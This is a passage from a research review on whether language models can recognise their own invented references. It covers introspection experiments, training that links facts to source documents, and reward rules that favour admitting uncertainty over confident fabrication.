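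*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could catch its own invented references without searching for them. The researchers picked 200 computer-science topics at random and asked GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3 and three sizes of Llama 2 for five titles on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and classed it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing result on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the worst model invented 76.7%.

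The researchers then questioned each model in two ways about the titles it had produced. In the first, they asked ten times whether the work exists and used the share of "yes" answers as the score.

The researchers questioned the model indirectly by asking who wrote the work. They asked in three separate sessions, so that no answer could influence another, and had the same model rate how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0% to 100%. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for details because invented accounts are less likely to agree.

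One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer lists Mark Braverman and three co-authors, another lists Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, and a third lists Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. No name appears twice, so all three pairs score zero:

overlap score = (0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0%

If two of the lists had been identical and the third completely different, the score would have been (100 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 33%. A reply that isn't a list of authors, such as a statement that the model can't find the reference, counts as no overlap.

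For GPT-4, the simplest direct question separated real from invented titles with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.878 for the indirect question. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model.

### A fake textbook with real authors

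GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as the authors. They wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the fake title got a perfect overlap score. For another invented title, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, GPT-4 named John Tukey in two of the three sessions. Tukey wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*.

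These errors resemble the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect with probes. Probes and indirect questions may therefore miss many of the same citations. If so, using both would help less than their separate scores suggest.

The opposite error is mistaking a real paper for an invented one. This happens when a model recognizes the title but can't name the authors, and the wrong names it gives vary from session to session. The error is probably common for obscure papers, because the models that Zhong and colleagues tested could rarely say who wrote them.

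Indirect questions may test recall better than they test whether a reference exists. Agrawal and colleagues define a hallucination as text with little or no basis in the training data, and they used Bing only because they couldn't search that data. A model that has memorized a fake reference should give the same authors each time, and that consistency would correctly indicate recall.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can be said to "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that better ways of generating text might prevent some of these inventions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also interprets their results as a sign that the model holds useful information but doesn't use it while writing. For checking references, though, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a publication index would be more accurate and that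 their own method is too expensive to be practical. Their experiment used models from 2023 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to how current assistants would perform.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Using separate sessions limits what these answers can show, because a new session contains the title but no record of how the model came to write it. The model can answer only from what it has learned about the title, and a different model trained on similar text might answer just as well.

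To report on its own state, a model would need privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs doesn't have. The usual test is whether the model predicts its own behavior better than another model can.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found such an advantage after training models to predict their own behavior. They asked each model about hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should predict "u". They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

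Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the result can't simply reflect one model being more capable. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

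Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%.

The ability was narrow. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, they couldn't predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5%.

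Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate its answer and then report the property it was asked about. That would help a model predict which reference it is going to write, but not necessarily tell whether the reference comes from memory or from a guess.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access in 21 open models that had no special training for the task. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. They calculated which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, and they asked the model which sentence was better English or whether each was acceptable.

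If a model could consult its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from different random starting weights. Song and colleagues found no such advantage after accounting for the models' similarity. On the 294 pairs that produced enough disagreement to be useful, the correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result.

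The two studies disagree partly because Binder and colleagues tested what models can learn to do, while Song and colleagues tested what models do without that training. Song and colleagues also point out that Llama and GPT-4o are very different models. GPT-4o might therefore predict Llama badly even if Llama has no access to its own internal states. Repeating the training experiment with near-identical models would help settle this.

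### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Deciding whether one can recall a reference is more like judging whether one knows an answer than like predicting the second character of a word. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of them would answer exam questions correctly. Without seeing the answers, the two models predicted Llama's results about equally well, and likewise Qwen's. In the study's highlighted example, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

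A program that always predicted success would have roughly matched those figures, because Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly. When the models could see the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the material.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest that comparisons of this kind can hide a real difference. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's activations could reveal a lot about another's success.

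On questions that only one of the two models got right, the probe using the model's own activations did about 5% better on facts but had no consistent advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in later layers, which would fit a signal from a model retrieving something from its own memory. This is encouraging for citations because a reference is also a fact that a model either retrieves or doesn't. But the study used probes and didn't test the models' own statements.

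Results on other kinds of self-knowledge are mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used records of their past behavior to predict how they would behave in tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the results, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 using the same records. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer did.

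### Accurate and grounded reports

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's report about its internal state to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that the report would change if the state were different. Suppose a model says that it recalled a reference. The report is accurate if the model did recall it, and grounded if the model would have said something else after guessing. An assistant that adds "from memory" to every citation will sometimes be accurate, but its reports aren't grounded.

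Lindsey adds two criteria. The model must not infer its state only from reading its own output, for instance by noticing that a volume number looks odd. It must also represent the state internally before describing it, a criterion the experiments didn't test directly.

Lindsey tested grounding by recording the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adding it to a model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

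Another experiment is closer to the problem of citations. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the text before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on the model's earlier activations.

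Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't show that a model monitors its own internal states, because it might just react to anything unusual. They repeated the injected-thought experiment with open models and added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this case too. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt and an injected thought, neither model could reliably tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

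They also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which a model judges the influence of its own memory. A prompt might suggest that the capital of France is Rome, while the model remembers Paris. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favored each answer and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. After seeing some examples, the model had to predict the level. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the remembered answer and 54% for the answer in the prompt.

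Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make the same predictions from the words "France" and "Rome" alone, as the model represents them before any processing. It was right 50% and 55% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier scored 57% and 50%, while the model scored 48% and 42%. The classifier had no information about what happened inside the model, so the model's success doesn't require that information either. They suspect that the classifier learned how common the names are.

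The same shortcut could make a provenance claim seem more reliable than it is. Since models are more likely to recall famous papers, a model could label every famous-sounding paper "recalled" and every other paper "inferred", and be right most of the time without access to how it produced the citation. A test would need to include invented papers that sound famous, as well as obscure papers that the model remembers.

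A model's activations can also contain information that the model can't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a linear probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were no better than chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. When the researchers altered a later layer instead, the model's score fell to 37.7%. Naboulsi's probe for invented citations might likewise detect a signal that the model can't yet use in its answers.

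### Moving the trace of an answer

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) traces what a model relies on when it says where an answer came from. The method uses the model's cache, which stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token at every layer. Later tokens draw on these numbers through attention. The numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the same question and answer leave different numbers in the cache if the model has read a different document first.

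The experiment had three steps:

1. The model read a one-sentence document and answered a factual question. If the document said that the capital of France is Tokyo, the model answered "Tokyo", as its instructions required. If the document was about snow, it answered "Paris" from memory.
2. The researchers changed part of the cache but left the wording of the question and answer alone.
3. They asked whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from what the model already knew ("knowledge").

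The researchers started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the painters of famous works, and tested two OLMo and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

| Change made after the answer | Source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the document that supplied a false answer | 0% |
| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the model's answer | 0% |
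| Replace the cached question and answer with those from a run that gave the same answer but reported the other source | 100% |
| Replace them with a cache from a run with the same kind of document | 0% |

*Results for all four models (Afendulev and colleagues).*

The first three rows rule out the simple explanation that the model rereads the document and checks whether it contains the answer. The models could quote the replacement documents, but their reports stayed the same.

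In the fourth row, two runs might both have answered "Paris", one after reading a document about France and the other after reading about snow. When the researchers moved the cached question and answer from the first run to the second, the model reported "context", although its document was still about snow. The opposite transplant made the model report "knowledge" even though its document stated the answer. The model's report therefore depended on a trace it left in the cache while answering.

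Afendulev and colleagues then found a pattern in the cached values that they could add or subtract to change the model's report. In the two smaller models, this reversed between 98.9% and 100% of reports, while random patterns of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the pattern while the model was still answering could also change the answer. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to prefer its own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the pattern made it give the document's answer in 73% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered from memory. The trace is therefore connected to both how the model chooses a source and how it later describes that choice.

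These percentages don't show how often a model reports its source correctly in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only runs in which the answer and the original report were the ones they expected before they changed anything. Filtering the runs this way was reasonable for studying what causes a report, and it excluded at most 8% of runs in most conditions. In a further test with paragraphs from Wikipedia, between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

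It is also unclear whether the trace records that the model used a document or only that a relevant one was available. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, the expected report is "context", even though the model already knew the answer and might not have used the document. Likewise, a research assistant might find the Vision Transformer paper in its search results, write the reference from memory, and report that it retrieved the reference.

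Most importantly for citations, the experiment separates context from memory. Recalled and inferred citations would both count as "knowledge", and Afendulev and colleagues didn't look for a trace that distinguishes them. If such a trace exists, a user would be more likely to find it by asking in the conversation where the model wrote the citation, because it would be gone in a new session.

### Forgetting who supplied a word

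Asking the model in the same conversation may not help if too much has happened since. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of human source monitoring for six open models. In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and made up a partner for it. It then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

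When asked immediately, every model identified all of its own words correctly, which was easy because the word was still in the text. Accuracy for words supplied to the models ranged from 47.9% to 100%, mainly because some models miscopied the word.

In a second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of word pairs before answering any questions about them. Their accuracy for their own words fell to 47.6%, compared with 66.4% for the words supplied to them. These averages combine two quite different conditions:

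| Condition | Own words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No feedback** | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| **Told after each answer whether it was right** | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

*Accuracy after a delay (Ranjan and colleagues). Guessing would give 50%.*

Without feedback, the models seemed to do much better on supplied words than on their own, but much of the difference probably came from a tendency to answer that a word came from outside. One version of Gemma 3 got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions. Feedback removed the imbalance but left average accuracy almost unchanged. With or without feedback, the models were only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds of word apart. Their stated confidence didn't predict which answers were right once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as the model and the condition.

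The task used single words and fairly small open models, so a larger assistant might keep track of full references much better. Still, an assistant with the same bias could invent a reference early in a long drafting session and later credit it to the user. The saved conversation would show who mentioned the reference first.

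## Training a model to store the source along with the fact

A model can't report the source of a fact if training left no record of that source. In ordinary pretraining, a paper's title appears at the top and many of its findings appear pages later, often in a separate chunk of training text, so the model can learn a finding well without learning to connect it to the title.

Researchers have tried to make models link facts to their sources by attaching an identifier, such as a title or a code, to each training document and teaching the model to give that identifier when it answers. Because the identifier refers to a document in the training data, the developer can check whether the model named the right one.

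Some developers already add source information to training text, but they do it to speed up pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and leaving it out for the rest. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels of this kind let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained normally on 100 billion. The developers of a large open model put content type, language, domain and source before each training text, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

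Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Cite Pretrain* that putting source hints before the text doesn't give a model the ability to cite. One likely reason is that a model that always sees the source first learns to predict text from a source, while citing requires it to predict the source from a fact.

### Source-aware training

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt with TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. They built 100,000 short documents from biographies of fictitious people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, and each fact appears in only one document. Each document also has an identifier that combines the first three letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston.

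Training had two stages. The model first continued pretraining on all the documents with their identifiers. It then learned from example questions, each with an answer and the identifier of the supporting document. These examples covered only half the documents, and the researchers tested the model on the other half. To cite those documents, the model had to use links it had formed in the first stage.

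The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model cited the test documents poorly. Khalifa and colleagues suspect the model had linked the identifier to the whole document instead of to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those answers. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document after its answer until it reached the identifier.

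The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Copying facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text than the same training without identifiers did. The recitation method did less damage, but the model has to write much more for each answer.

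### Passive and active indexing

Huang and colleagues tried the idea on about 390 million tokens of more varied text: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of fictional documents written after the models' original training data ended. They used titles as identifiers, and a language model wrote new titles where the originals were missing or duplicated.

In passive indexing, the title simply follows each chunk of text. Active indexing adds synthetic questions and answers that teach the link in both directions:

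- **Source to fact:** The question names a document and asks about something in it, such as when the White House was built according to the article "White House".
- **Fact to source:** The question requires information from several documents, and the answer gives the right title after each claim.

Other language models wrote this material, which came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times as long as the original text. Every version of the model then learned from the same example answers with citations.

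| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example answers only** | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| **Passive indexing** | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| **Active, source to fact** | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| **Active, fact to source** | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| **Active, both directions** | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

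*Share of citations that were correct, for Qwen2.5-7B (Huang and colleagues). For Wikipedia and web pages, any document that supported the claim counted. For the others, the model had to name one particular document.*

Active indexing worked much better than passive indexing except on Wikipedia, where the model could already cite many articles. Even with active indexing, more than two-thirds of the model's citations were wrong in most settings. The strict scoring explains only a small share of these errors. In a check on the fictional documents, 7% of examples cited a different document that also supported the answer.

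A model can memorize which title belongs to a document without being able to get from a single fact to that title. In a further experiment using only the fictional documents, after extra repetitions of the training text, the model trained with passive indexing named the right title for 74.6% of documents when given the full text, but only 6.0% of the time when given just a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

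Larger models cited sources more accurately, especially with active indexing. With active indexing, citation accuracy on the fictional documents rose from 10.5% for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 24.4% with 7 billion and 30.8% with 14 billion. With passive indexing, accuracy on these documents stayed near 2% at every size, but it rose from 17.1% to 27.1% on Wikipedia and from 7.1% to 9.3% on web pages. GPT-4.1 answered questions about the scientific papers far better than any of these models but got none of the citations right. The citation comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1, because Huang and colleagues could restrict only the other models to titles in the collection.

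Most of the loss in ordinary ability seems to come from further training on a narrow set of texts, not from the identifiers. After training on the fictional documents alone, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell from 56.0% to 50.5% with active indexing and to 50.8% with no titles. However, active indexing takes more computation. Its longest run took 320 GPU-hours, compared with 43 for passive indexing.

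### DebugLM

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, train a model to name the dataset, rather than the document, behind its behavior. A developer who finds a harmful answer could then see which dataset to inspect or remove. They gave a separate tag to each of five datasets, which covered fictitious authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. They used the first four for instruction tuning and the last for a later stage of reinforcement learning.

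The model sees each training example in two forms. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special trigger comes before the question and the dataset's tag follows the answer. The training minimizes a weighted sum of the prediction errors on the two:

total loss = ordinary loss + β × loss with trigger and tag

The constant β sets how much the tags count. After training, the model gives a tag only when a developer adds the trigger.

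On new questions, Llama-3-8B named the right dataset 95.9% of the time and Qwen-3-8B 95.7%, averaged over the five datasets. But a separate classifier with 1 billion weights, given only the text of the answer, scored 98.0% and 98.6%, respectively. Medical advice doesn't look much like a biography of an invented author, so a model can identify the dataset from the topic or style without any memory of where it learned the answer.

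Mo and colleagues argue that DebugLM does more than recognize style. When they turned two datasets into multiple-choice questions and asked for only a letter, DebugLM still named the dataset reliably, while the outside methods failed. However, the outside methods were given only the letter, without the question that DebugLM had. A fair comparison would give the classifier the question too.

Another test combined facts from two separately tagged sources in one question. Both correct tags appeared somewhere in Llama's ten sampled outputs 99.6% of the time, but only 30.1% of its answers were correct. The model could evidently identify the sources without recalling the facts, which suggests that it often inferred the tags from the question.

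DebugLM may also reduce general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1% and Qwen's from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues compared the trained models with the original ones, so the additional training as a whole, rather than the tags, could have caused the drop.

### When the identifier can be guessed

A model can guess titles as well as tags. Before the main study, Huang and colleagues taught a model with about 1 billion weights to answer TriviaQA questions and cite Wikipedia, without any indexing. It answered 34.7% of the questions correctly but named the right article for 59.6%. The source for a question about a person is often the article about that person, so the model can name the article without knowing the answer.

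After active indexing, the model still makes mistakes that look like guesses. When asked about Boston's efforts to widen access to communications technology, it cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The correct document had a less obvious title, "Boston's Infrastructure Development Initiatives: Paving the Way Forward".

Huang and colleagues respond with a test on the fictional documents. They used a text-similarity program to rank all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer, and noted the position of the right title. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the right title ranked near the top, and 40.0% of the time in the hardest group, where its average rank was 761. Guessing the most similar title can't explain the 40.0%, but the language model may be better than the similarity program at guessing which title fits.

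Random identifiers are a stronger test because they contain no clue to the topic. When Khalifa and colleagues replaced the surname codes with eight-digit numbers, the model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. With 100,000 documents, guessing would almost never succeed, so the model must have learned the numbers from its training data.

The model may not have learned which fact belongs to which identifier, though. If the six facts in a person's biography are spread evenly over three documents, a model that knows only which documents mention that person will still pick the right one a third of the time. Khalifa and colleagues showed that questions about different people with the same surname produced very different identifiers. They could go further by comparing questions about the same person that are answered in different documents.

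Models can also learn the form of a citation without learning its content. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about legal contracts and cite evidence codes. The model added codes to 89% of its answers, but they describe this as a formatting habit unconnected to finding the evidence. In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) fine-tuned a model to cite an Ontario tenancy law. The share of its citations that matched no real provision fell from 81% to about 15%, but it scored only 0.148 out of 1 for naming the right provisions. That score is imprecise because the test had 27 questions.

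Khalifa and Huang's programs let a model cite only documents whose identifiers are on a permitted list. This rules out invented citations but makes wrong ones harder to detect, because every wrong citation names a real document and passes an existence check.

### Many sources and much larger collections

Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in one document, but a well-known fact may appear in thousands. A reader who wants support for a claim can use any reliable source, and Huang and colleagues score their Wikipedia and web-page citations on that basis. A provenance claim, however, must be about the documents the model learned from. If thousands of documents each contributed a little, naming one would be misleading, and a truthful report might be that the fact is common knowledge in the training data.

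Researchers have also tested these methods only on a small scale. The corpus that OLMoTrace searches is nearly 12,000 times the size of Huang and colleagues' collection. A larger collection has more similar titles for a model to confuse. Accuracy on the fictional documents was 46.7% when the model learned only that collection and 24.4% when it also had to learn the others, though part of that gap may reflect the larger proportion of synthetic text in the smaller experiment. Mo and colleagues likewise don't know whether their tags would work for millions of overlapping sources.

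The methods may scale further, because accuracy rose with model size and was still rising when the synthetic text reached 16 times the length of the original documents. Developers also don't need to make every document citable. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the training only to sources known to be reliable, and for scholarly citations a developer could start with published papers. It is unknown whether the model would keep the links between facts and sources through trillions of tokens of other training.

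### The named source may not have produced the answer

In both citation methods, the model writes an answer and then predicts an identifier from the question and answer together:

P(answer, identifier | question) = P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer)

This formula doesn't require the two steps to use the same memory. The model might know a fact from pretraining and then name a document it saw later that contains the same fact. In Huang and colleagues' check on the fictional documents, 6.2% of examples had the right citation but a wrong answer, so the model can find a source without correctly recalling what it says.

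Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing closes this gap because the model learns each fact together with its source. Producing a document's identifier would then be evidence that the document both supports the answer and shaped it. Their experiments show only that the document supports the answer. Showing that it shaped the answer would require removing it from training and checking whether the answer changes, as in the tests of memorization described earlier. The fictional documents come closest to showing this, since the model had no other obvious place to learn their contents.

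### Testing for recall with paired documents

A developer could test for recall by writing pairs of fictional documents about the same subject, in the same style, with different facts. Each document would get a random identifier. A model that goes by topic would have no reason to prefer one member of a pair, so it would choose correctly about half the time. If it recalls the identifier for a share r of the facts and guesses evenly for the rest, then:

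share correct = r + (1 − r) ÷ 2

A score of 80% would mean that the model recalls the identifier for about 60% of the facts. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses a similar idea to test external tools that trace a model's answers to their sources. The test uses an invented encyclopedia and decoy documents that resemble the true source.

The developer should then train a second copy of the model with the two identifiers in each pair swapped. If the citations also swap, they depend on what the model saw in training rather than on a clue in the text. This would still leave open whether the model used the cited document to produce its answer. To test that, a developer could adapt the cache experiment by Afendulev and colleagues. They would move the trace of an answer learned from one document into a run where the model learned the same answer from another, and check whether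 the model then cites the first document.

The test should also include questions whose answers are easy to guess but appear in none of the documents, and it should let the model answer without naming a source. A model that has learned to add an identifier to every answer will fail these questions, even if it remembers the documents it was trained on well.

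## Rewarding honest statements about where a citation came from

A developer can discourage automatic labels and confident inventions by changing what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, a guess can't lose points. The developer needs a scoring rule that gives "I'm reconstructing this reference, and it may not exist" more points than a fluent but invented citation.

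### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose such a score for tests, and it also works as a training reward. A right citation earns 1 point, an admission of uncertainty earns 0, and a wrong citation loses t/(1 − t) points. Here t is a confidence level between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses and states in the prompt. If the model's citation has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

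p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for citing is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. With t = 0.9, a wrong citation loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for citing is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 points, so the model does better by admitting that it isn't sure. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.5 points, so the model should cite.

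| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong citation | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.8 | Cite |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.6 | Cite |
| **0.75** | 3 | 0.2 | Cite |
| **0.9** | 9 | −1.0 | Admit uncertainty |

Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating in the instructions how confident a model must be before it answers. A single model can then score best at every confidence threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers less readily scores best when the penalty for errors is high, and one that answers more readily scores best when the penalty is low.

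Some developers use one fixed penalty instead. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. An abstention therefore scores higher than an invented answer, whereas right-or-wrong grading gives both 0.

### Getting a model to follow the threshold

Stating a confidence threshold during training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The training prompt in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave the required confidence and the penalty for each mathematics problem. He, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the trained model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. They reproduced the failure and traced it to group relative policy optimization (GRPO),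 a common training method.

GRPO scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model abstains in four of eight attempts and gives a wrong citation in the other four. With t = 0.5, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong citation earns −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The abstentions therefore score +1 and the wrong citations −1. With t = 0.9, a wrong citation earns −9, but the average and standard deviation also grow ninefold, so the scores stay the same and the larger penalty has no effect.

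Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the difference, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare. This explains their reproduction well, but it may not fully explain the original failure, because the earlier study lists a different algorithm, PPO, as its default.

He and colleagues removed the division, so the scores in the example become ±0.5 and ±4.5. Penalties at high thresholds could then dominate training, so they multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the best choice, because all three rewards are multiplied by the same positive number.

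With this method, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model did abstain more often as the threshold t rose. Averaged over eight tests, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its remaining answers from about 68% to 81%, which is still below the 90% requested.

The results were much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts and the closest of the eight tests to a request for a little-known paper. A larger model, with 30 billion weights, got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. Across ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 36.8 percentage points, compared with about 37.5 for a model that always answered with 8.3% accuracy. The trained model abstained more than one trained with ordinary grading, which limited its losses, but the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be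 right. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such tests mostly reflect missing knowledge, which leaves few solvable questions for the model to pick out.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model for a citation and a number giving its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the two together:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to:

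p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If a citation has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20. If the chance is only 5%, stating 0.05 gives an average reward close to 0, while stating 0.95 gives about -0.81.

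This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Stating a confidence of 0.7 is like agreeing to answer at every threshold below 0.7 and to abstain at every threshold above it. Adding up the threshold rewards from 0 to the stated confidence q, with a weight of 2(1 − t) at each threshold t, gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in Damani and colleagues' formula. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves more generally that, under broad conditions, a reward built this way gives a model no incentive to misstate its confidence, whatever non-negative weights the developer chooses.

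Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
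|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base model)** | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| **Right-or-wrong reward** | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| **Reward with confidence** | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

*Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers (Damani and colleagues).*

The confidence reward almost eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other questions, stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. A developer who wants calibrated citations should train on citations rather than rely on training with general question-answering.

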